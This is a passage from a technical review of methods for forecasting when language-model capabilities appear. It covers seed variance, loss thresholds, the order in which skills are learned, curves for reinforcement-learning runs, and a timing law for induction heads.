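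Extrapolation is harder in practice, because nobody knows the lowest achievable loss and the fit has to estimate it. Lourie and colleagues fitted the formula several times to independent samples of 128 runs. The curves agreed near the data but spread apart at larger sizes, because the estimates of the lowest achievable loss varied so much.

Assumptions about the lowest achievable loss can reverse a conclusion about which of two designs is better. Transformers contain normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside the network within a manageable range. Developers can put these layers before each block (pre-norm) or after it (post-norm). Pre-norm did better at the sizes Lourie and colleagues tested. When they let each design have its own lowest achievable loss, the fitted curves predicted that post-norm would eventually overtake pre-norm. When they assumed that both designs had the same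 lowest achievable loss, pre-norm stayed ahead. They trusted the result closer to the data and chose pre-norm, which the field had also settled on after several years of research.

Errors in forecasting loss carry over to capability forecasts based on predicted loss. Lourie and colleagues also found that models with the same training data and the same loss got similar scores on several multiple-choice tests, whichever of the two designs they used. Better tuning should therefore improve the capability trend as well as the loss trend, although it won't smooth out the trend on tasks where scores change irregularly with scale.

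### Whether another seed would give another answer

Even a well-tuned series usually contains only one run at each size, so it can't show how much results vary between random seeds. Zhao and colleagues studied this variation by training small transformers with 250 seeds at each size on counting and 200 on addition.

In the counting task, the model is given two numbers and must write every number from the first to the second. Training sequences had up to 30 numbers, and the test required 60. In the addition task, the longest numbers had 35 digits in training and 40 in the test. Passing these tests therefore requires a method that works on longer problems than those in training.

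At many sizes, the runs formed two clusters, those that learned such a method and those that didn't, so the shape of a scaling curve can depend on the seed. In two series of models trained on the same counting data with the same hyperparameters, accuracy jumped at one size with seed 93 but rose almost in a straight line with seed 205.

For addition, Zhao and colleagues counted a run as successful if it got at least 20% of the longer sums completely right. None of the smallest models succeeded. Successful runs first appeared when the networks had three layers, or two attention heads per layer. The most common result jumped suddenly, as mentioned earlier, only at larger sizes, once the share of successful runs had gradually grown larger than the share of failures.

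Training only one model at each size can make a capability seem to emerge at a much larger size than it really does. If a fifth of the runs at some size would succeed, one run has an 80% chance of failing, while 20 runs have a 99% chance of including at least one success. Extra seeds at small sizes can therefore give earlier warning of a capability and improve the estimate of the uncertainty.

Random training failures can also look like a real decline with scale. On the counting task, average accuracy fell and then rose as Zhao and colleagues made the networks wider. Accuracy among successful runs improved throughout, and the average fell only because a smaller share of runs succeeded. Some of the nonmonotonic trends in Lourie and colleagues' 46 tasks could have the same cause, although checking this would take many more training runs.

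### The same pattern in language models

Zhao and colleagues retrained 80 partly reset copies of a finished model because training a large language model hundreds of times would be far too expensive. They used the 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, an open model family from Alibaba, and reset its last attention layer and output layer. They repeated the experiment with several mixtures of news text and MMLU questions.

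When MMLU questions made up 5% of the training data, most copies scored close to zero. At 10%, they split into the low and high clusters already described. Above 20%, all 80 copies scored at least around 25%, the score expected from guessing. Raising the share of MMLU data therefore had much the same effect as using a larger model. The 1.5-billion-parameter version split the same way at lower shares of MMLU data, though the appendix gives only 20 seeds per mixture for that model.

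A score of zero on a multiple-choice test is worse than guessing and means that the model didn't give a valid answer at all. These copies differed mainly in whether they had relearned the answer format, and only some of the copies in the higher cluster also showed knowledge of the subject. The experiment is therefore good evidence that chance can decide whether a model passes a test, but weaker evidence that it decides what a model knows.

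Zhao and colleagues also trained small language models from scratch to turn statements into questions. The training examples fitted both a rule that moves the first auxiliary verb to the front and a rule that moves the main one. Only the second rule correctly turns "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" On sentences where the rules differ, models with three layers mostly scored around 70%. Models with six layers were better on average but less predictable. Most scored 100%, but some scored zero because they had consistently learned the wrong rule.

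All-or-nothing marking can create sudden jumps, so the clusters might have come from the metric. For addition, Zhao and colleagues recorded each model's highest loss on any token in each answer, which changes smoothly as a model improves. The runs still formed clusters. So did the MMLU copies trained on 10% exam questions when scored by their loss on the correct answers. In a statistical test, the probability that a single-peaked distribution would produce such a pattern was less than 1 in 1,000. With 5% exam questions, all the models had near-zero accuracy, so the clusters were visible only in the loss.

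The distribution of ordinary training loss across the 80 copies had a single smooth peak, so a forecaster could predict a run's loss very accurately and still not know which cluster the run would end up in.

Resetting part of a finished model differs from training one from scratch, but Baherwani and colleagues found similar randomness in ordinary pretraining. In the Pythia models, the seed also affected when a skill appeared. Nobody knows how common this is in the largest models, because developers don't train them repeatedly from different seeds.

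### What one run per size would show

Suppose successful runs score 80% on a test and failed runs score zero. The chance of success rises steadily from 0.2 to 0.8 over five model sizes, each several times larger than the last.

| | Size 1 | Size 2 | Size 3 | Size 4 | Size 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Average score over many seeds | 16% | 28% | 40% | 52% | 64% |
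| One possible series of single runs | 0% | 0% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Another possible series | 0% | 80% | 0% | 80% | 80% |
| A third possible series | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 80% |

The first and third series look like sudden emergence, but at different sizes. The second looks like a noisy or nonmonotonic task. Across all possible series, weighted by probability, a developer would see one clean jump 42% of the time and at least one drop in score 55% of the time. In the remaining 4% or so, all five models would get the same score. None of the series would show the gradual rise in the average.

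With many seeds at each small size, a forecaster could fit one curve to the chance of success and another to the score of successful runs, and extend both. Estimating the chance of success takes many runs. Two successes in ten runs are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%, at 95% confidence. With 16 successes in 80 runs, the range narrows to about 12% to 30%. The chance of success is zero below some minimum size, so a curve fitted only to models below that size can't predict where successes begin.

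If the developer can do only one run at size 5, the best forecast is an 80% chance of a score around 80% and a 20% chance of a score near zero. More small runs could make the 80% figure more reliable, but the developer couldn't use them to predict which outcome the large run will have.

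## Using scale results to predict progress within one training run

A developer may want two kinds of forecast during a large training run. An onset forecast gives the step at which a skill will first appear, and is most useful while the model still scores at chance. A trend forecast gives the later value of a score that is already rising. The run's own scores are enough for a trend forecast. Before a skill appears, those scores are flat and there is no trend to extrapolate, so forecasting onset requires information from other models.

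### From a loss to a training step

Pretraining loss offers a way to borrow it, in three steps:

1. Estimate the loss at which the skill appears, using earlier models.
2. Predict the new run's loss at every step.
3. Read off the step at which the predicted loss reaches the estimated one.

The estimate in step 1 can come from smaller models that already have the skill. If none do, it can come from a finetuning forecast like Snell and colleagues', which is also expressed as a loss.

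For example, take the one-billion-parameter model from the first section, with two million tokens per step, and suppose that the formula for finished runs also holds partway through a run. The loss after t steps is then

L(t) = 2.174 + 10.33/t^0.3658

and the run reaches a loss threshold η at step

t = (10.33/(η − 2.174))^2.734

| Loss at which the skill appears | Forecast step | If the true loss is 0.02 higher | If the true loss is 0.02 lower |
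|---|---|---|---|
| 2.60 | 6,100 | 5,400 | 7,000 |
| 2.40 | 35,000 | 27,000 | 44,000 |
| 2.30 | 170,000 | 110,000 | 270,000 |

An error of 0.02 nats moves the date by less than 1,000 steps when the threshold is 2.60. At 2.30, where the curve is much flatter, the same error moves it by 60,000 steps in one direction or 100,000 in the other. For small errors,

relative error in steps ≈ 2.734 × (error in loss)/(η − 2.174)

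so the date becomes less certain as the threshold gets closer to 2.174, the lowest loss this model can reach. The formula gives an error of about 13% at 2.60 and 43% at 2.30. A mistake in the predicted loss curve has the same effect as a mistake in the threshold, and the two can add up.

Snell and colleagues allowed a margin of 0.1 nats. Around a threshold of 2.30, that margin would cover step 35,000 to nearly step 13 million in this run. If the true threshold were 0.13 nats lower than the estimate, the model would never learn the skill.

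A larger model makes the date easier to predict, because it can reach a lower loss. With two billion parameters and the same batches, the loss would fall below 2.30 nats at about step 47,000, and an error of 0.02 nats would move the date by about 27%. The forecaster can also do the calculation before the run starts, which gives much more notice than any method that needs the run's early checkpoints.

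### Do models with equal loss have equal abilities?

The calculation assumes that a skill appears at about the same loss in models of different sizes. The best-known evidence comes from *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, which followed models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters through training on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. The runs lasted 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens, with a checkpoint about every 43 billion. When the researchers plotted scores against loss for each of 12 datasets, the checkpoints from all three models fell on the same curve. On eight datasets, scores improved from the start. On the other four (MMLU, C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K), all three models stayed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2.

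The evidence for a shared threshold is narrower than the evidence for shared curves, because the threshold of 2.2 is based on only three training runs. The researchers also trained 28 smaller models from scratch. These fell on common curves too, but all of them stayed close to chance on the four harder datasets. As a further check, the researchers used published results for Meta's LLaMA models, which covered question answering and common sense but not exams or maths. The threshold is also approximate, and at two million tokens per step, the gap between checkpoints would be more than 21,000 steps.

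Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, tested more systematically what changes the relationship between pretraining loss and performance. They used over 6,000 checkpoints and measured performance by test loss, which is the model's loss on the correct answer when given the question. Test loss followed this formula:

L_test = K × (L_train − E₁)^κ + E₂

E₁ is the lowest loss a model can reach on the training text, E₂ is the lowest it can reach on the test, and K and κ are fitted constants. Mayilvahanan and colleagues then changed one part of the set-up at a time and retrained. Changing the training data moved the curve a lot. Changing the model's size, context length, learning rate or learning-rate schedule made almost no difference, and replacing the transformer with Mamba, a design without attention, changed the curve only slightly.

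Four of their models show this well. Each has about 420 million parameters and had been trained on about 8 billion tokens. Two were trained on C4, a collection of web pages, and two on a version of the Pile, a more varied collection that includes scientific papers and code. All four had nearly equal losses on a third collection, FineWeb-Edu.

| Model | Training data | Loss on FineWeb-Edu | Loss on HellaSwag answers | Loss on MMLU answers |
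|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | C4 | 3.31 | 2.94 | 5.04 |
| Llama | C4 | 3.29 | 2.95 | 5.33 |
| Mamba | The Pile | 3.32 | 3.23 | 4.51 |
| Llama | The Pile | 3.32 | 3.26 | 4.46 |

The models trained on C4 did better on HellaSwag and worse on MMLU. Within each pair, the two designs did about equally well, though the MMLU gap between the two C4 models was not trivial.

These results concern test loss, which depends only on the probability the model gives to the right option. Forecasts of when a capability will appear usually concern accuracy, which also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that the formula fitted test loss on ARC-Challenge, a science test, just as well for a Mamba model that never scored above chance on it. So test loss can improve predictably for a whole run without accuracy starting to rise.

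Lourie and colleagues call the similarity in capabilities between models of equal loss the perplexity-capability correspondence. (Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss.) They point out that it can hold even when nobody can predict the capabilities in advance. If a smaller model learned to do arithmetic at a loss of 2.3, a larger model trained on the same data should learn it at about 2.3 too. But the correspondence can't be used to predict what will happen at a loss that no earlier model has reached, and the largest runs reach such losses in the final part of training.

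Some skills don't appear at the same loss in models of different sizes. Induction heads, for example, form after about the same amount of text whatever the model's size, and by then a larger model has a lower loss. Chance also matters. Zhao and colleagues found that copies of a model with similar training losses could end up with very different exam scores. It is therefore better to treat a loss threshold as the middle of a range than as a fixed point.

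### What can move the date

Even small changes to the data can move the threshold. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found slightly different curves for models trained on the Pile and on a deduplicated version of it. If a developer changes the mixture partway through a run, for example to add more maths near the end, a threshold from models trained only on the old mixture may no longer apply.

The learning rate causes a different problem, because it changes the loss curve itself. Many developers use a schedule called warmup-stable-decay, which holds the learning rate constant for most of the run and lowers it at the end. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) shows the loss falling much faster as soon as the decay begins. Under the other common schedule, which lowers the learning rate gradually along a cosine curve, the loss falls more slowly at the end.

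One explanation compares training to following a river through a valley. At a high learning rate, the model bounces between the sides of the valley as it moves downstream. Its loss stays high because it is partway up the slope. Lowering the learning rate lets it settle at the bottom, where the loss reflects how far downstream it has moved.

In the worked example, the loss is 2.327 at step 100,000. Suppose the developer starts lowering the learning rate there, and the decay quickly lowers the loss by a further 0.03 nats. The run would then pass the threshold of 2.30 soon after step 100,000, rather than at step 170,000. The evidence so far suggests that the skill would also appear early, because Mayilvahanan and colleagues found the same relationship between training loss and test loss under both schedules.

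A forecaster who knows the planned schedule can account for its effect on loss. *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules* (Luo, Wen and colleagues, 2025) predicts loss from the sum of the learning rates so far, plus extra terms for the drop that decay causes. Fitted to a few schedules, the formula accurately predicted whole loss curves for schedules with other shapes and lengths. *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) gets good predictions from a simpler model, in which one fitted constant, 0.21, works across schedules, model sizes and run lengths, though those experiments used small images instead of text. Both methods predict loss, so they improve step 2 of the calculation but don't reduce the uncertainty about the threshold.

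Pretraining loss is much less useful for predicting capabilities once pretraining ends. "Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective" notes that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, can raise scores on MMLU and GSM8K. It also cites earlier research in which models with the same pretraining loss performed differently after finetuning. A skill missing at the end of pretraining may appear during these later stages, at a point the loss threshold can't predict.

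### The order in which skills appear

Models learn skills at different times but seem to learn many of them in a similar order. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested checkpoints of open models from four families on 91 small tasks. Fifty-three were simple, such as copying a string or naming a country's capital. The other 38 combined simple tasks. For example, turning "run" into "RUNNING" requires changing the verb's form and capitalising it.

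For each model, Liu and colleagues ordered the tasks by when accuracy first passed 80%. The rank correlation between two models' orderings averaged 0.81, and the lowest was 0.64. The paper refers to nine models (36 pairs), but its main table of correlations includes a tenth, Pythia 2.8B, and so has 45 pairs.

Copying and simple questions about pronouns came early. Changing upper case to lower case came next, followed by plurals and verb forms, then translation, and finally harder tasks such as multi-step arithmetic. Combined tasks usually appeared no earlier than their parts, but in 22 of the 76 cases they appeared before at least one of their parts. In three of those, they appeared before both, and all three involved picking out a first letter.

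The agreement depends on using a fixed pass mark. When Liu and colleagues defined onset as reaching half or 80% of a model's own best score, the average correlation fell to between 0.50 and 0.53, and for some pairs it was below 0.1. They attribute the drop to the flaw already described in half-maximum rules, that a weak model can pass without learning the task. The fixed pass mark may also make the agreement look stronger than it is, because tasks that a model never learned all count as appearing last, so two models agree about any task that neither learned.

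The order in which skills appear is useful for noticing that a run is ahead of or behind others, as Liu and colleagues propose, but it doesn't predict when a skill will appear. A developer might know that models tend to learn translation after plurals without knowing whether it will take 5,000 more steps or 50,000. The study also used only about 20 checkpoints per model, so it can't separate skills that appear close together.

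Liu and colleagues also predicted the learning curves of 26 combined tasks without using those tasks' scores. They represented each task by a function vector, an average of the model's internal activity when it does the task correctly. Tasks with similar vectors tend to have similar learning curves, so the method predicts an untested task's accuracy from the others:

predicted accuracy at step t = w₁a₁(t) + w₂a₂(t) + …

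Here a₁(t) is the accuracy on another task at step t, and its weight, w₁, depends on how similar the tasks' vectors are. The predictions had an average R² of 0.68 to 0.84, depending on the model. This R² is a squared correlation, so a curve with the right shape can score well even if it is too high throughout. The average error was between 7 and 20 percentage points.

Every accuracy on the right-hand side comes from step t, the same step as the prediction. The method can therefore estimate accuracy on an untested skill at that step, but it can't predict accuracy at later steps. To predict accuracy at step 50,000 from step 10,000, a forecaster would need forecasts of all the other tasks' scores at step 50,000. The function vector also comes only from prompts that the model answered correctly, so it isn't available for a skill the model doesn't have.

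### Extending a trend during pretraining

Once a score has started to rise, the run's own checkpoints become more useful. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* tries to improve on forecasts based on loss or compute by measuring how well a model predicts solutions written by stronger language models, which serve as experts. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still assign a high probability to the important steps when it reads them.

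The model reads the solution once, and the researchers score its prediction at every token:

measure = Σ(w_t × m_t)/Σw_t

The score m_t might be 1 if the expert's token is among the model's five most likely tokens and 0 if it isn't. The weight w_t determines how much that token counts, and might be higher for rare tokens. Ten scores and eight weightings make 80 possible measures. For each measure, the researchers fit a curve to the first half of the available checkpoints. They keep the measure whose curve best predicts the second half.

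They tested this on OLMo-3-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters whose developer publishes checkpoints from throughout training. For each of ten multiple-choice benchmarks, they used checkpoints up to step 80,000 to fit accuracy separately against their measure, loss and compute. They compared the predictions with the accuracy at step 1.4 million, after about 18 times as much compute. The table gives the errors in percentage points.

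| Benchmark | Expert-solution measure | Loss | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.3 | 9.4 | 10.5 |
| MMLU | 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| ARC-Easy | 4.9 | 0.1 | 3.6 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 6.9 | 8.6 | 0.0 |
| Average of all ten | 2.4 | 5.9 | 5.5 |

The new measure had less than half the average error of either alternative because it avoided very large errors, but it gave the best forecast on only five of the ten benchmarks. Someone forecasting a single benchmark couldn't have known in advance which method to trust.

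A forecaster at step 80,000 would also have to predict the measure's value at step 1.4 million before converting it into accuracy. The researchers tested this prediction separately, over a shorter distance. On six harder reasoning benchmarks, they fitted the measure up to step 350,000 and extrapolated it to about four times the compute, with an average error of 3% of the measure's range. For a version of the model in post-training, they extrapolated it to nearly twice the compute, with an average error of 3.8%.

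These are trend forecasts. On HellaSwag, all three curves fitted the early checkpoints well, so accuracy was already changing in a regular way before step 80,000. If a model's accuracy were still at chance, it would have no relationship to the measure that a curve could fit. The paper says it hasn't shown that accuracy can be extrapolated on hard reasoning benchmarks, where accuracy is most likely to still be at chance. On those benchmarks, the measure can still show that the model is getting better at following a solution, but not when it will produce one.

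### Reinforcement-learning runs

After pretraining, developers often use reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems, a program checks its answers, and each update makes the successful kinds of answer more likely. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of problems solved during such runs:

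R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

C is the compute used so far, in GPU-hours. R₀ is the starting pass rate, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B controls how steeply the pass rate rises. With B = 1.7, roughly the value in their largest run, the model makes 24% of that gain by half of C_mid, 76% by twice C_mid and 91% by four times C_mid.

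That run trained a model with 8 billion parameters on maths problems for 100,000 GPU-hours. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours, leaving out the first 1,500 because the pass rate rises differently at the start. They predicted a ceiling of 64.5%, and the rest of the run followed the curve closely. For a larger model, Meta's Llama 4 Scout, they fitted the curve to 16,000 hours and extrapolated to 45,000. The lead factors are 2 for the first run and 2.8 for the second.

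The predicted ceiling depended heavily on the choice of curve. A power law, the usual choice for pretraining loss, predicted a ceiling of 100% when fitted to the same part of the 8-billion-parameter run. Leaving out the first 5,000 hours instead of the first 1,500 lowered its prediction to 74%, while the S-shaped curve still gave 64.5%.

Turning the S-shaped curve into a date brings back the problem with flat curves. Solving for compute gives

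C = C_mid × ((R − R₀)/(A − R))^(1/B)

If the pass rate starts at 30% and the ceiling is 64.5%, the predicted pass rate reaches 60% at 3.1 times C_mid. Khatri and colleagues repeated one experiment three times and estimated a margin of error of two percentage points for the ceiling. Varying only the ceiling within that margin gives a range from 2.5 to 4.3 times C_mid.

The forecasts also require a stable run. Khatri and colleagues' original training method broke down after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when over 10% of the model's answers were so long that they had to be cut off. The S-shaped curve can only rise and level off, so it can't predict a breakdown. Khatri and colleagues measured the pass rate on problems from the same collection as the training problems, and in runs with small batches it kept improving after scores on other benchmarks had stopped rising.

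In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested how well such forecasts carry over to other subjects. They trained one copy of Qwen3-14B on maths and another on maths with some programming. They fitted curves to the first 200 steps, then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. The forecasts were reliable for maths benchmarks but much less reliable for programming and planning. Forecasts of the average score were better than those for single benchmarks, because random ups and downs partly cancel out.

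Cheng and colleagues compared the S-shaped curve with a straight line in the logarithm of compute, a line that has no ceiling. Both fitted the first 200 steps almost perfectly and diverged only after that. The maths run stayed closer to the straight line, while the mixed run levelled off as the S-shaped curve predicted. A forecaster therefore couldn't tell from the early data whether progress was about to slow down. Cheng and colleagues also proved, for a simplified model of training, that both curves are good approximations over a limited range, so a close fit is weak evidence for either one.

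Neither study forecasts when a model will acquire a skill it lacks. In this kind of reinforcement learning, a model can't learn directly from a problem it always gets wrong, because every attempt receives the same reward and none is reinforced over the others. Khatri and colleagues drop such problems from each batch. The model can only start to improve on them by solving one by chance or by learning something useful from other problems.

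Repeated sampling before the run can show whether such successes are possible. On BoxNet, a reasoning task, the original Qwen model succeeded in 3.8% of attempts but solved 34% of the problems at least once in 1,024 attempts. After Cheng and colleagues trained it on maths, these figures rose to 9.9% and 51%. On several maths benchmarks, the same training raised the model's success rate per attempt but reduced the share of problems it solved at least once in 1,024 attempts. Rare successes before training are therefore a sign of what reinforcement learning might strengthen, but it can also make some of them rarer.

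## Predicting the onset of a capability from the training settings

Researchers can predict the onset of a few simple skills before a run begins, using only settings that the developer chooses, such as how much text the model processes at each step. They need no checkpoints from the new run and no estimate of its loss. Because the forecast is available at step zero, the lead factor has no upper limit. The best example is Aoyama and colleagues' law for induction heads.

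### Scoring an induction head

Their measure was the prefix-matching score, which Olsson and colleagues had introduced. The test text is a random sequence of n tokens, usually 50, written twice. For each token in the second copy, the score records how much of a head's attention goes to the token that followed its first occurrence, then averages the results:

score = (1/n) × Σ (attention from position i to position i − n + 1), for i from n + 1 to 2n

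For example, in the sequence "k q z k q z", the second k is at position 4, and an induction head should attend to position 2, the q that followed the first k. A perfect induction head scores 1, while a head that spreads its attention evenly scores about 0.014 when n is 50.

Aoyama and colleagues plotted the best head's score over training and took the onset from their three-segment fit. Most of their models were two-layer versions of GPT-2 with 50 million parameters, trained on a billion tokens of web text.

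### What moved the onset

The batch size, B, is the number of passages the model processes in one step, and the context length, C, is the number of tokens in each passage, so one step covers B × C tokens. Aoyama and colleagues varied B from 4 to 512 with C fixed at 1,024, then varied C from 4 to 2,048 with B fixed at 16. With larger batches or longer contexts, induction heads formed after fewer steps but more tokens.

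Longer contexts also made the score rise more steeply, and with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer, induction heads never formed. Over 95% of such short passages contain no repeated pair of tokens, so the model has almost no examples of copying to learn from. In a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper, Tom Lieberum reported that models easily learned induction on artificial data with a context of only four tokens, so a short context doesn't by itself prevent models from learning induction.

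To separate the effect of repetition from that of length, Aoyama and colleagues kept the batch size and context length fixed and changed the share of passages that contained a repeated pair. More repetition made induction heads stronger but had no clear effect on when they started to form. When only 30% of passages contained a repeated pair, no induction heads formed.

A further 60 models, trained on generated text, showed how much repetition is enough. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the passage, and reliability is how often such a token is followed by the same token as before. The boundary between success and failure was roughly

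reliability = 0.156/frequency^0.378

This requires a reliability of 37% at a frequency of 10%, and 20% at a frequency of 50%. The boundary doesn't hold for ordinary text. In 64-token passages from the web text used in the main experiments, the frequency is about 17% and the reliability 7%, far below the boundary, yet models trained on such passages do form induction heads. One possible reason is that the generated text spread its repetition evenly over all words, which real text may not do.

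### The timing law

Aoyama and colleagues fitted a formula to the onsets of 35 models. They had trained 29 of these themselves, with 50, 125 or 350 million parameters, and the other six were Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion. The onset in steps is

U = K/(B^0.37 × C^0.62)

where K = e^13.26, or about 574,000. Multiplying by the B × C tokens in each step gives the onset in tokens:

N = K × B^0.63 × C^0.38

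For a small run with B = 16 and C = 1,024, the two powers in the first formula are 2.79 and 73.5, so U = 574,000/(2.79 × 73.5), or about 2,800 steps. For Pythia's settings, the two powers are 13.0 and 113.

| | B | C | Tokens per step | Predicted onset in steps | Predicted onset in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small run | 16 | 1,024 | 16,384 | 2,800 | 46 million |
| Pythia | 1,024 | 2,048 | 2.1 million | 390 | 0.8 billion |

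The Pythia models should need only a seventh as many steps but 18 times as many tokens.

Predicted and observed onsets in tokens had a correlation of 0.986. This probably overstates the law's accuracy, because each model's predicted and observed onsets are step counts multiplied by the same B × C. In a stricter test, the law was fitted to 28 of the models and used to predict the onset in steps for the other seven. Over five such splits, it explained between 77% and 93% of the variation.

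Model size, from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, had no significant effect on when induction heads formed. The estimated effect was almost exactly zero, but the 95% confidence interval for a model 100 times larger runs from 45% earlier to 78% later. All the models above 350 million parameters were also Pythia models trained with the same batch size and context length.

If model size doesn't affect when induction heads form, no single loss threshold marks their onset across models. By the formula in the first section, the smallest and largest Pythia models in the fit would differ in loss by about 0.7 nats while both were forming induction heads.

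### Where the law bends

Aoyama and colleagues trained models with three seeds for each of six combinations of settings. They report the average onsets as what appear to be base-10 logarithms of the step, which can be converted back into steps and compared with the law.

| B | C | Average observed onset (steps) | Onset from the law (steps) | Error of the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 20,300 | 15,600 | 23% too early |
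| 16 | 256 | 6,700 | 6,600 | 2% too early |
| 16 | 1,024 | 3,200 | 2,800 | 13% too early |
| 16 | 2,048 | 2,900 | 1,800 | 37% too early |
| 128 | 1,024 | 970 | 1,300 | 34% too late |
| 512 | 1,024 | 810 | 780 | 5% too early |

These errors are mostly larger than the differences between seeds. Doubling the context from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens should have cut the number of steps by 35%, but cut it by only 11%. Increasing the batch from 128 to 512 should have cut it by 40%, but cut it by only 16%. Larger batches and contexts bring the onset forward less and less, and a power law can't capture this because its exponent is fixed.

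Aoyama and colleagues expect the onset to stop changing with batch size once larger batches no longer improve each update. They also suspect that very long contexts could delay it. Developers of large models often use batches this large and contexts this long, so the law would probably predict that induction heads form earlier than they do in those models.

The law also omits some settings that matter. Aoyama and colleagues used the same peak learning rate in all their own runs, so they couldn't estimate its effect. Howe's experiment with a halved learning rate suggests the effect is large.

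### The forecast for Pythia

In Pythia's public checkpoints, the jump comes somewhat later than 0.8 billion tokens. Li (2026), in *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint*, followed the 160-million and 410-million-parameter models through 22 checkpoints each and measured previous-token heads, the earlier-layer heads on which induction heads depend. Their score was close to zero up to about 0.5 billion tokens. In both models, it was 0.37 at step 512 (1.07 billion tokens) and 0.95 at step 1,000 (2.1 billion). Induction followed between 1 and 4 billion tokens. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) reports that induction heads form around step 1,000 in all seven Pythia models it examined.

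Much of the gap comes from the definition of onset. The law predicts when the score starts to rise, while someone looking at a graph is more likely to place the jump at its steepest part or its end. The previous-token score must have started to rise between steps 256 and 512, and the predicted step, 390, is within that range.

The definition of onset matters even more in small runs. Aoyama and colleagues fitted separate laws for how often the model correctly completes a repeated pair and for the average rank of the correct token. With B = 16 and C = 1,024, attention starts to shift at about step 2,800 and the rank starts to improve at about step 3,400, but accuracy doesn't start to rise until about step 9,200. A forecast based on the attention shift would therefore place the rise in accuracy at about a third of the actual step.

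Coarse checkpoints make it hard to date an onset precisely. The checkpoints listed in *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) go from step 256 to 512 and then to 1,000, so an onset at step 550 looks the same as one at step 950. Other public model families are worse. The first checkpoint of the original OLMo models comes after 4 billion tokens, when induction heads have probably already formed. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) avoided this problem by retraining the smallest Pythia model and saving a checkpoint every 100 steps.

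Part of the gap may be real. Pythia's batch and context are both large, and the law tends to predict the onset too early in that range. Pythia also uses rotary embeddings, which rotate parts of each token's representation by an amount that depends on its position, while GPT-2 learns a separate vector for each position. When Li trained two-layer models on an artificial copying task, those with learned positions formed the circuit after 600 steps and those with rotary embeddings after about 940. The choice of position encoding can therefore change the onset even if model size doesn't.

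Pythia isn't an independent test of the law in any case, because its models were among the 35 used in the fit.

### Why there is a long wait

The law for induction heads describes a pattern in the data but doesn't explain it. In *The emergence of sparse attention*, Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025) derived a similar law from the mathematics of training. Sparse attention is attention concentrated on one or a few tokens, and induction heads need it in two layers.

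Their task has a single relevant token. The model reads a sequence of T tokens, each a random vector of d numbers, and the correct answer depends only on the last one:

y* = W* × x_T

The model takes a weighted average of all the tokens and multiplies the result by its weights, W. It has to learn both the correct weights, W*, and which token to attend to.

At first, attention is uniform over all T tokens, so the relevant token makes up only 1/T of the average and the weights get a very weak learning signal. Attention gets no signal, because the weights start at zero and the output is then zero wherever the model attends. Shifting attention can reduce the loss only after the weights have improved a little. The shift then gives the weights a clearer signal, and as they improve, the signal for attention also gets stronger. The loss therefore stays almost flat for a long time and then drops suddenly.

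Two numbers are enough to follow this process. One is w, which measures how far W has moved towards W*. The other is a, the difference between the attention score of the relevant token and that of any other token. The share of attention on the relevant token is

α = 1/(1 + (T − 1) × e^(−a))

Both w and a start at zero, so α starts at 1/T. Zucchet and colleagues assumed that T and d are large and that training follows the gradient in infinitely small steps. Close to the start, α is then approximately (1 + a)/T, and the equations for training become

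dw/dt = (1 + a)/(√d × T)

da/dt = w/(√d × T)

The rate at which a grows depends on w, which is zero at the start. The rate at which w grows depends on a, but it also has a constant part, so w moves first. With λ = 1/(√d × T), the solution is

w = sinh(λt)

a = cosh(λt) − 1

Both eventually grow in proportion to e^(λt). In the same approximation, the loss is (1 − λ × sinh(2λt))/2. The time it takes to fall by a fraction ε is therefore about

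t = (√d × T/2) × ln(2ε × √d × T)

The logarithm changes slowly, so the wait is roughly proportional to √d × T. Doubling the sequence length T roughly doubles the wait, while doubling the dimension d lengthens it by about 40%.

Simulations of the full equations agreed closely, with a wait proportional to d^0.49 × T^0.99. But the approximation gets the constant wrong. For d = 64, T = 512 and an 80% fall in the loss, it gives 18,000 units of training time, while the law fitted to the simulations gives about 5,600. The approximation assumes that attention grows linearly with a, but it grows exponentially. Using α ≈ e^a/T instead removes the logarithm and gives a wait of about 1.25 × √d × T, or 5,100 units in this example.

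### How repetition shortens the wait

If the relevant token appears r times in the sequence, uniform attention gives it r/T of the total instead of 1/T, which strengthens both signals by a factor of r. The wait becomes proportional to √d × T/r, so four appearances cut the wait to a quarter of what it would be with one. The simulations matched this prediction almost perfectly.

Repetition across different sequences also helps. Zucchet and colleagues made the relevant token the same fixed vector in a share p of the training examples and a random one in the rest. The wait is then proportional to

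√d × T/√(p² × d + (1 − p)²)

For d = 64, repeating the same vector in 10% of examples shortens the wait by 17%, and repeating it in half of them shortens it by 75%. The model learns the correct output for the repeated vector first, which is enough to start moving attention to the right place. It can then learn the other vectors faster. If every example used the same vector, d would have no effect on the wait.

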